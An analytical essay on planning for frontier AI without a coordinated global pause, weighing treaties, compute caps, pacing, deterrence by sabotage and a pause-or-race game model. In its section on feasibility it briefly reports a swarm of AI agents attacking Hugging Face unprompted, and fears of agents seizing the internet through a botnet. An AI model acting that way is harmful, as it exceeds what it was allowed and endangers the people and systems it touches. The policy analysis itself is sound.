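# Planning on the assumption that no coordinated global pause on frontier AI will happen

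## What a global pause would be, and what it means to plan without one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. In 2026 a small number of companies do that work, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with several Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Some people in the field, including some who run these companies, think that coming systems could escape human control or help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Some have proposed a global pause, meaning a binding, coordinated halt to building more capable frontier AI, joined at least by the United States and China. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The labs did not stop. Many people who work on AI safety now make the no-pause assumption,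 which means they choose their strategies as if the chance of a global pause were zero, whatever they think the chance is.

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the model does well on very large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a machine's speed.) The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A thousand AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about a month to perform 10^24 operations.

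The third term, recursive self-improvement, means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He runs Anthropic, so he has seen this from the inside, but he also has a commercial interest in how people regard it. If he is right, anyone who wants a halt has less time to arrange one than diplomacy ordinarily takes.

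### Four proposals that people confuse

The word "pause" covers at least four proposals, and an objection that sinks one of them may leave the others untouched.

A single company can stop on its own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this individual restraint and describes two ways of doing it. A company that is ahead can "burn" its lead, using the time to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. Both options are attractive because they don't need anyone else's consent. But burning a lead gives a company only as much time as the lead is long, and the companies still racing continue to create the risk. According to an account from Fudan University, Anthropic similarly believes that a laboratory pausing alone would lose ground technically and commercially and achieve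 much less for safety than a coordinated pause.

The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a milder version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too, and moves the staff to products and to alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). The company sets its own terms for the pause and resumes training if nobody follows. The pause is partly an attempt to bring about a wider halt, so its success depends on how rivals respond, but a company can begin without a treaty.

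A global pause requires something like a treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most concrete model in the recent literature. It bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The draft also restricts research that advances frontier capabilities, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute, and a limit on training alone would gradually become less effective. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors might police such restrictions, notes that companies could go on serving the models they already have. People who use a chatbot at work would keep it but wait longer for a better one.

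A pause also doesn't have to be permanent. Lennart Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals would eventually end the limits, because broad restrictions hold back the benefits of AI for as long as they last.

An international compute cap is a limit, agreed between states, on the computing power used to train or run an AI system. The Scher draft includes one, which is why people tend to treat "cap" and "pause" as synonyms, but whether a cap amounts to a pause depends on how high it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four of them specify a cap on training: 10^24 FLOP in the Scher draft, 10^25 in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in those by Miotti and by Aguirre. The other four deal mainly with verification and leave the number open. The lowest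 cap would prohibit training a new DeepSeek-R1, while the highest, a thousand times larger, would allow a developer to use some two hundred times DeepSeek-R1's compute.

Some proposals limit the speed of computing clusters as well as the total computation used in a training run. Miotti would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre those faster than 10^20, and both would regulate smaller ones. A speed limit keeps developers from building a cluster that could quickly exceed the training limit. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, banning the training of new ones would not be enough. Authorities would also have to monitor what chips were running, even in small clusters.

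Finally, pacing means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing would give companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm that they have, but that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He set out three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

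Limits on recursive self-improvement fall between pacing and pausing. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation, separately from pacing itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also keeps the two apart in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The distinction matters because a law could forbid companies to hand the whole research process to AI systems while letting human-led research continue at any speed.

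### Who would have to take part

A company's board can decide to pause its own work, but a global pause needs the US and Chinese governments to agree, because the leading developers are in those two countries and each government would fear that the other's companies were carrying on. The Scher draft proposes a US–China executive council, which could later admit other states, with a technical body under it to handle verification. Finke assumes a wider membership of China and the NATO states, and still expects some countries outside the agreement to have a small but real ability to develop frontier AI.

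It helps that there are few laboratories. They would have to open their training plans and some of their research to inspection, and their staff would have to be willing to talk, because the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers as well as on counting chips.

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Carlsmith thinks this dependence on a few companies gives significant leverage to anyone who wants to restrain development. The regime that *The Closing Window* describes uses that leverage by tracking chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. A pause would therefore involve Taiwan and the Netherlands whether or not they had seats on the council.

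### A forecast, a planning assumption and a value judgement

"There won't be a pause" can be a forecast that a pause is unlikely, or a planning assumption that people should act as if none will happen. People who say it often also make a value judgement, that a pause would be bad. Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

Amodei's November essay shows how easily a forecast that governments and companies won't pause merges with a judgement that they shouldn't. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons for calling it undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI brings great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. (He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.) The first reason applies to a pause that China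 stays out of or cheats on, but it has little force against one that China keeps. The other two count against any pause.

On 7 December, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported for Fox Business that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China, but warned against delays by the United States alone. This position fits the November essay better if his main objection was to a one-sided pause than if he thinks the lost benefits would make even a universal pause a mistake. Either way, a reader who took "infeasible and undesirable" as a single claim would have missed that he was open to one kind of pause.

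Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, combines the claims differently. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a good deal. He is unsure how much of that restraint is feasible in today's world, especially between states, and he worries that some versions would concentrate power dangerously. He concludes that people should build the brakes, meaning the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. *The Closing Window* states this aim more exactly, as ensuring that major governments could still restrict frontier development sufficiently if they came to believe that continuing it posed unacceptable risks. Someone can want that capacity while thinking that a pause is very unlikely, or that a pause today would be a mistake.

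Moving from a forecast that a pause is unlikely to a plan that assumes it won't happen is the step that most needs an argument. Suppose, using invented figures, that a foundation sees a 5% chance of a political window, a period in which the governments that matter would agree to a pause. It has money for one more research team. A team working on verification would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the window opened, for an expected reduction of 0.5 points. A team working on better safety tests would cut the risk by 0.3 points whether the window opened or not. Verification is therefore the better use of the money, but a foundation that rounds its 5% down to zero would give verification no value and fund the tests.

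If the tests were instead worth a full point, they would be the better choice at 5% as well as at zero, and the rounding would do no harm. Whether a low probability can be treated as zero therefore also depends on what the preparation would achieve and what else the same people could do. An engineer who builds monitoring tools inside a company may do the same work whatever the chance of a treaty, so treating it as zero saves attention. But the rounding can determine the outcome when a foundation or government office is deciding which options will exist in five years.

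People who plan on the assumption that no pause will come may help to make it true. Carlsmith warns that expecting rivals to race can be self-fulfilling when each side would slow down if it expected the other to. How far that describes Washington and Beijing is a factual question, but a planner with any influence cannot treat the 5% as wholly independent of the plan.

### The weak and the strong form

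The no-pause assumption also has a weak form, that there will be no global pause before AI can automate AI research, and a strong form, that there will never be one.

If Amodei is right about the pace of AI progress, the weak form covers a short period, and a planner can say a good deal about who will be in power and what they want. The strong form must also hold after AI has begun to change economies and armies, when Carlsmith thinks political will might shift dramatically. A defender of the strong form can reply that a halt would then come too late, because automated research would outrun any negotiation or governments would have lost the means to enforce a limit. That may be true, but it is an additional claim about technology and state capacity, and several years of failed diplomacy do not establish it.

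The two forms also rule out different work. Under the weak form, a planner should drop any strategy that relies on a treaty to give human researchers extra years before automation begins. Work on chip tracking or verification is still valuable, because a halt might come later. Under the strong form, that work is worth doing only if it serves another purpose, such as checking compliance with a pacing agreement. The dividing line is also unclear. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as having already started but wants a speed limit to prevent the "full" kind, so he evidently places the line somewhere in the future.

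A strategist in 2026 who expects the decisive choices about AI to fall within about four years has reason to lower their forecast for a pause, because much about that period already looks settled. Donald Trump's administration will govern the United States while the critical systems are built, and Xi Jinping will govern China. One of three American companies will probably build those systems first. International institutions will barely function, and states will trust one another less than they have for a generation.

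Other questions remain open: whether China will invade Taiwan and cut off America's main source of new chips, whether Congress will restrain the president, and whether Europe will still be an American ally. This uncertainty is a reason to spread effort over several strategies. Transparency rules for laboratories would be useful in many of these futures. Verification protocols for a pause would be vital in some and irrelevant in others, most obviously in a war between the United States and China. They can still be worth including, though a small field with four years to work may spread its effort too thinly if it prepares for so many futures.

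## The case for planning without a pause

Amodei rejected a pause in November 2026 on the grounds that it is infeasible and that it is undesirable. Either ground supports planning without one. If governments and companies can't bring about a pause, even people who would welcome one should put their effort elsewhere. Governments should also turn down a pause they could have if it would do more harm than good. Some people hold only that a pause is infeasible.

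### Why a pause looks infeasible

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing or stopping AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on after democracies slowed. That month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asked for limited rules and wanted much stronger action only once there was better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

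By September two developments had changed Amodei's mind about slowing, though not about stopping. They were recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

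Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue the point about states more fully. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote. They call a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers stop either immediately or when tests show that a model has a hazardous ability such as hacking, "more an aspiration than a viable plan". Armed forces want those abilities, so a test result meant to trigger the halt would also give each military a reason to continue. A treaty would not help without a way to check compliance, because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own.

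Hendrycks and colleagues object to a halt that nobody can verify and nobody will enforce. Whether inspectors could verify one is a technical question, and researchers have published a good deal on it since March 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues don't argue against restraint itself, and they think a state that let AI systems run AI research as fast as possible would probably lose control of them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

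Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, since September 2023. The early versions required the company to have stricter safeguards ready if a model reached a certain level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures.

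Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer stopped to work on safety while others with weak protections went on, those others would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also concedes that the situation Anthropic fears had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise.

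In an accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't establish that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. The ambiguity made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, at a time when American politics had turned against regulation. Some safeguards were also beyond any single company. The research institute RAND had judged that its highest standard for protecting a model from theft could not currently be met, and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

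Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Some conditional promises survived in an appendix. Anthropic said it would delay development if it had a significant lead and could not yet make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all its serious competitors could make such an argument and it had yet to match them. It promised no delay for the case in which close rivals have weak protections, which is the case it expected. (These are the February terms. Anthropic had issued three revisions by the end of May.)

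All this supports the view that a lone pause achieves little, but it doesn't show that a joint pause is infeasible. A company that will delay when its competitors are careful has a reason to want an agreement. According to Fudan University, the company's June 2026 statement made verification a condition of any joint pause.

### Why a pause might be undesirable

The first argument against a pause, even one that China honors, is that it would delay AI's benefits. In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. If that forecast is right, more people would die for every year a pause delayed those cures.

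Amodei also believes that developers can make AI safe while they continue to build it. In the November essay, he argued that the odds of disaster depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-made systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. If he is right, a pause would give up large benefits to avoid a risk that careful work could make very small.

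Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the industry's best current practice badly inadequate for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. He adds that Amodei has to believe careful work will be enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise the industry's standards. Amodei's need to believe this is a reason to want more evidence for it, but doesn't make it false.

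People with no stake in an AI laboratory have also argued that a pause would do harm. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate among people worried about AI. One participant, Nora Belrose, predicted that a pause would drive the least cautious researchers to countries that hadn't joined and lead to illegal laboratories in those that had. She also expected political pressure to force governments to lift the pause abruptly as countries outside it caught up. Most of her predictions concern a pause that important countries haven't joined, but illegal laboratories and disputes over when to resume could also cause problems for a universal one.

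Alexander's own worry is about a pause that never ends. He guessed that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that without AI, civilisation had a more than 50% chance of dying or declining severely within a century, most likely because of engineered pandemics. Someone who accepts these guesses can fear AI and still oppose a permanent ban. Alexander still thought that short, well-designed pauses could improve the odds a lot.

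### What to do with the extra time

Amodei thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or serious cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that studying them to solve the alignment problems of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

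Others held a similar view at the time. According to *Pause For Thought*, the organisers of the 2023 debate couldn't find anyone to defend the letter's simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Some preferred a "surgical" pause, with the leading developers stopping just before AI became dangerous, when alignment researchers would have the most advanced systems to study.

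By September 2026 Amodei thought the models had become good enough to learn from, because they misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct. He believes that if slowing down gave developers even another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants the technology used.

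This reasoning supports a pause in 2026 about as well as it supports pacing. Someone who accepts it but still rejects a pause must rely on the other arguments, about rivals and lost benefits, or think that researchers need a steady supply of new models to study. It is also a reason not to read too much into the failure of the 2023 letter, since a proposal that came too early may deserve a different answer later.

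### Pacing as the alternative

A planner can begin on Amodei's September plan without waiting for a treaty, because the first of its three steps, embedding evaluators in AI companies, needs only a willing company. The evaluators would check training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace. The other two steps need progressively more cooperation. Coordination among democracies also needs their governments to take part, and coordination with China needs the Chinese government. In November, Amodei paired this last step with keeping American export controls. By then, a White House accord had recommended steps similar to those in his plan across the industry.

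His five principles for legislation would turn much of this into law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, sets out what each would require:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block training as well as release.
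- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security had not kept up.

The last of these is close to a pause, because a regulator could use it to stop a training run until the developer's safety work caught up. Unlike a global pause, it applies to one model at a time and doesn't depend on China. Amodei also wants a federal law to leave states free to go further. Mowshowitz reports that he opposes letting companies escape liability merely by complying with the law.

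Anthropic has started on some of this alone. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, though safety researchers can use it at once. It has also delayed its next model's main training from November to January at the earliest. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident caused the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when others won't, but it has still chosen to slow down here.

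Competition with China makes pacing difficult too. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese competitors. Amodei hopes pacing will gain an extra year or two, which is longer than that lead. If the democracies slowed alone, they would use up their lead before they had gained that time, unless export controls slowed China as well. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways of holding China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is persuasive for a delay of two or three months, but a two-year delay would need much of the same Chinese cooperation as a pause, which looks infeasible because that cooperation is absent.

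### Deterrence as the alternative

Hendrycks and colleagues propose restraining the AI race through the threat of sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first covertly, for example by corrupting its training runs, and as a last resort by attacking its data centres. Knowing this, each state would be deterred from making the attempt. They think the major powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. They also propose keeping AI chips from terrorists and building up domestic chip manufacturing.

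Deterrence needs no signed agreement, which is its main attraction for anyone who thinks a treaty impossible. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours cooperation over racing, finds it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while. Deterrence could also lead to war. If laboratories became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, only the threat of missiles would remain.

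MAIM is also hard to reconcile with the claim that states can't restrain one another, because it requires each state to detect a dangerous project and respond with force. Hendrycks and colleagues fault the moratorium for lacking verification and force, but states that acquired both could use them to enforce an agreed halt.

### The race as a two-player game

Game theory can help examine the claim that each side will race whatever the other does. In a simple example, two governments each choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers mean outcomes a government prefers.

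| A government's own choice | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side pauses. Pausing is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth one point more whatever *p* is, so both governments race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they say a pause is infeasible. Trust does not help, because even a government that is certain its rival will pause does best by racing.

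Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5, because the winner might lose control of what it builds. Racing is then worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Pausing is still worth 1 + 2*p*, so it is better when *p* exceeds two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If each side is confident enough that the other will pause, both pause and neither has a reason to cheat. If confidence is low, both race, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

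With the other numbers fixed, one game becomes the other when racing alone is worth less than 3, the value of a joint pause. If a government values winning safely at 4 and losing control at 0, racing alone falls below 3 when it puts the risk of losing control above 25%, and reaches 2.5 at 37.5%. A catastrophe would also hit the side that had paused, so it is more realistic to apply the risk to every outcome in which somebody races. At a 37.5% risk, a government should then pause if it thinks the other is more than about 56% likely to do so. At a 10% risk, racing is still the better choice whatever the other does. That fits what Hendrycks and colleagues fear, which is that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk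 that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

Deterrence also lowers the value of racing alone. If the threat of sabotage cut that value from 2.5 to 2 and no other payoff changed, the confidence needed for a pause would fall from two-thirds to one half.

Countries that don't trust each other will race in either game, so the fact that both are racing in 2026 doesn't show which game they are in. Declarations are also poor evidence, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma wants its rival to pause too, and so has good reason to announce that it would do the same. Better evidence would come from acts that do little harm to an honest government but would hurt one that was cheating, such as opening its own data centres to inspection. Confidential risk assessments would also help if they leaked or if officials acted on them, since a government whose advisers put the risk of losing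 control at 40% should behave differently from one whose advisers put it at 2%.

The value of a lead also matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter as well. If a small advantage wouldn't lead to domination, racing alone is worth less than 4 even for a government that doesn't fear losing control. Evidence that a few months' lead brought a decisive military advantage would instead support treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

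If pausing is a prisoner's dilemma, a planner can expect no pause until somebody changes the payoffs, for instance by penalizing cheating. In an assurance game, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, so a forecast of no pause can be self-fulfilling, as Carlsmith warned.

### Who gains if a pause is impossible

Companies that sell frontier AI profit when people believe nobody can stop the technology, and critics think this should affect how much weight their executives' opinions get. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. In September, when Karpf wrote, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Every measure Amodei proposed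 would benefit Anthropic. Karpf also argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that regulation could change what companies find profitable.

Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. If they earn much less than the company's engineers, they will apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and points out that bank supervision works because the law requires it. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators, which answers part of Karpf's objection, but a statute would still have to specify who pays them.

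In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The six-week delay, which Amodei announced at the end of that month, and the transfer of more than a hundred technical staff to safety and security work are some evidence of restraint. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up by taking these steps. Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have seen much of a sacrifice.

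Amodei's call for mandatory testing in June also invited suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of wanting strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Critics can find a selfish motive whether he opposes a pause or demands regulation, so motive alone can't settle whether he is right about either.

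It does affect how much weight to give his word on whether a pause is feasible. In the race game, the payoffs that matter for a global pause are those of governments. A company's payoffs are different because it collects the revenue from staying in the race while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. Its executives may therefore honestly report that nobody they deal with would stop, and still be poor guides to what two frightened governments would do.

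## The case for keeping a pause in the plan

Two groups think planners are wrong to leave a pause out of their plans. Some think the danger is so great that a pause should be the aim of policy, however unlikely it looks. Others doubt that a pause will come, or aren't sure they want one, but think governments and companies should build the means to carry one out.

### A halt as the aim

Four organisations are best known for asking for a halt. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 open letter. PauseAI, a protest movement, wants governments to ban training runs above a compute threshold until developers can show their models are safe. ControlAI campaigns for limits on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent most of its history on technical research and turned towards policy and public communication in 2023.

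MIRI has published the most systematic argument. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four courses the world could take. They favour a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has good reason to think it can continue without risking catastrophe, which could take decades. They accept that there isn't enough agreement or political will for a halt now, so for now they ask for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if they decided to.

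The second course is a US national project, in which the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. The third is light regulation, which lets private companies carry on with little interference, roughly as in 2025. The fourth is mutual threats of sabotage, much like the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. Barnett and Scher rate each course on four risks. "Lock-in" here means the world getting stuck in a harmful condition, such as a global dictatorship.

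| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project does badly because seven things have to go right. The United States would have to keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war with countries that feared losing, and overcome any limits in hardware or software. It would also have to align the systems, turn its lead into a decisive advantage over every other state, and stop anyone at home from using the project to seize power. If each step had an 80% chance of success and the steps were independent, all seven would succeed only about 21% of the time. They aren't independent, since a long lead would make several of the others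 easier, so the combined chance could be a good deal higher.

Barnett and Scher's main objection to light regulation is that it won't last, because governments will step in as AI becomes important to armies and economies. Until then, they expect foreign states to steal models that companies can't protect, and competition to leave no time for dealing with surprises. They also expect some developers to release highly capable models for anyone to download, including people who want biological weapons. They doubt that heavy investment in defensive technology, one proposed remedy, would keep up, because such weapons look easier to build than to defend against.

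The prediction that governments would step in has held up fairly well. Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 giving the government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before release, according to *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Threats of sabotage get a better rating on loss of control because they would slow AI development. But they depend on an awkward balance in which each country's security is tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, yet loose enough for a rival state to monitor and sabotage its AI projects. Each state must also be able to act before its rival gains a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher suspect this could require so much mutual monitoring that the arrangement would resemble an Off Switch.

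Barnett and Scher's comparison doesn't depend entirely on MIRI's pessimism about alignment. Without the loss-of-control column, the halt still does at least as well as every other course on each remaining risk. The weakness is that the table compares a successful halt with a national project that has only been attempted. They list the difficulty of implementing a halt among its drawbacks, along with slower benefits from AI, but neither affects the ratings. A halt that half the world ignored would look much worse. Anyone deciding where to work also needs to know how likely a successful halt is, which the table doesn't show.

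### Infeasible or untried

Three months before the pause letter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned the usual rejection of slowing down AI. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) begins with people who fear that somebody will build a machine that takes over the world. They can try to build a safe one first, or try to prevent anyone from building one, at least until it is clearer how dangerous it would be. Grace thought the second option obvious enough to deserve serious consideration. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the essay, her central point is that people working on AI had come to treat slowing down as impossible or not worth trying, without thinking about it enough to justify rejecting it so strongly.

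Grace also sees a double standard. Researchers work hard on designing a safe superintelligence before anyone builds a dangerous one, even though the task is enormous, but they treat the apparent difficulty of slowing down AI as a reason to drop the idea. She doubts that slowing down is much harder.

Societies have held back before from technologies that could be very valuable. They have made little use of geoengineering, for example, or of trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. But neither gives a country much of an advantage over its rivals, so both were easier to give up than frontier AI would be.

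Grace's argument shows that people had dismissed a slowdown without carefully examining whether it could be done, but it doesn't show what they would have concluded if they had. In 2022 hardly anyone had tried to arrange one, so the belief that it was impossible rested mostly on intuition. People have tried since then, and a forecaster who accepts everything Grace wrote can still conclude from the results that a halt is unlikely.

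### Whether to say so in public

Many people who would welcome a halt don't say so, and some advocates think this is both wrong and unwise. In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour wrote that they had heard many people in AI safety reason that a halt would be best but is infeasible, and that anyone who asked for one would look extreme and lose a hearing on smaller measures. These people therefore keep quiet about wanting a halt, while taking care never to state an outright falsehood. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

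They also consider it bad strategy. When they argued for stopping, they often heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. Everyone who kept quiet made that reply more convincing and made it harder for others to speak up. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, then new. They believed that many people who praised these policies in public privately thought a saner world would stop altogether, and they complained that Amodei had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme position.

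Readers of the post objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't misrepresent their preference. Another, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have made progress if they had refused to compromise. A third questioned whether the hidden supporters existed, since people who don't call for a halt may not want one.

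The minimum-wage reply works for anyone who will state the larger preference when asked. Another commenter cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as someone who seemed not to. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Altman talked about jobs. The researcher Gary Marcus told the senators that jobs were not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world", but still did not mention extinction.

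Nate Soares of MIRI makes a friendlier version of the case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that people treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful when the speaker sounds ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously when the speaker treats the threat as obvious and serious. Soares is drawing on his own conversations, so this is weak evidence about how a sceptical senator would react.

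### Spending influence on a lost cause

The main objection to aiming for a pause is that advocates have limited influence. Lawmakers spend only so much time on AI, and advocates who use that time to ask for something nobody will grant may get nothing, when they might have won mandatory testing or whistleblower protections.

The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous AI is, as well as on the politics. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advocacy group could raise either the chance of a halt by one percentage point or the chance of a testing law by twenty. A moderate puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks a halt would cut it to 5% and a testing law to 17%. By these estimates, campaigning for the halt reduces the risk by 0.15 percentage points and campaigning for the law reduces it by 0.6, so the law is the better cause.

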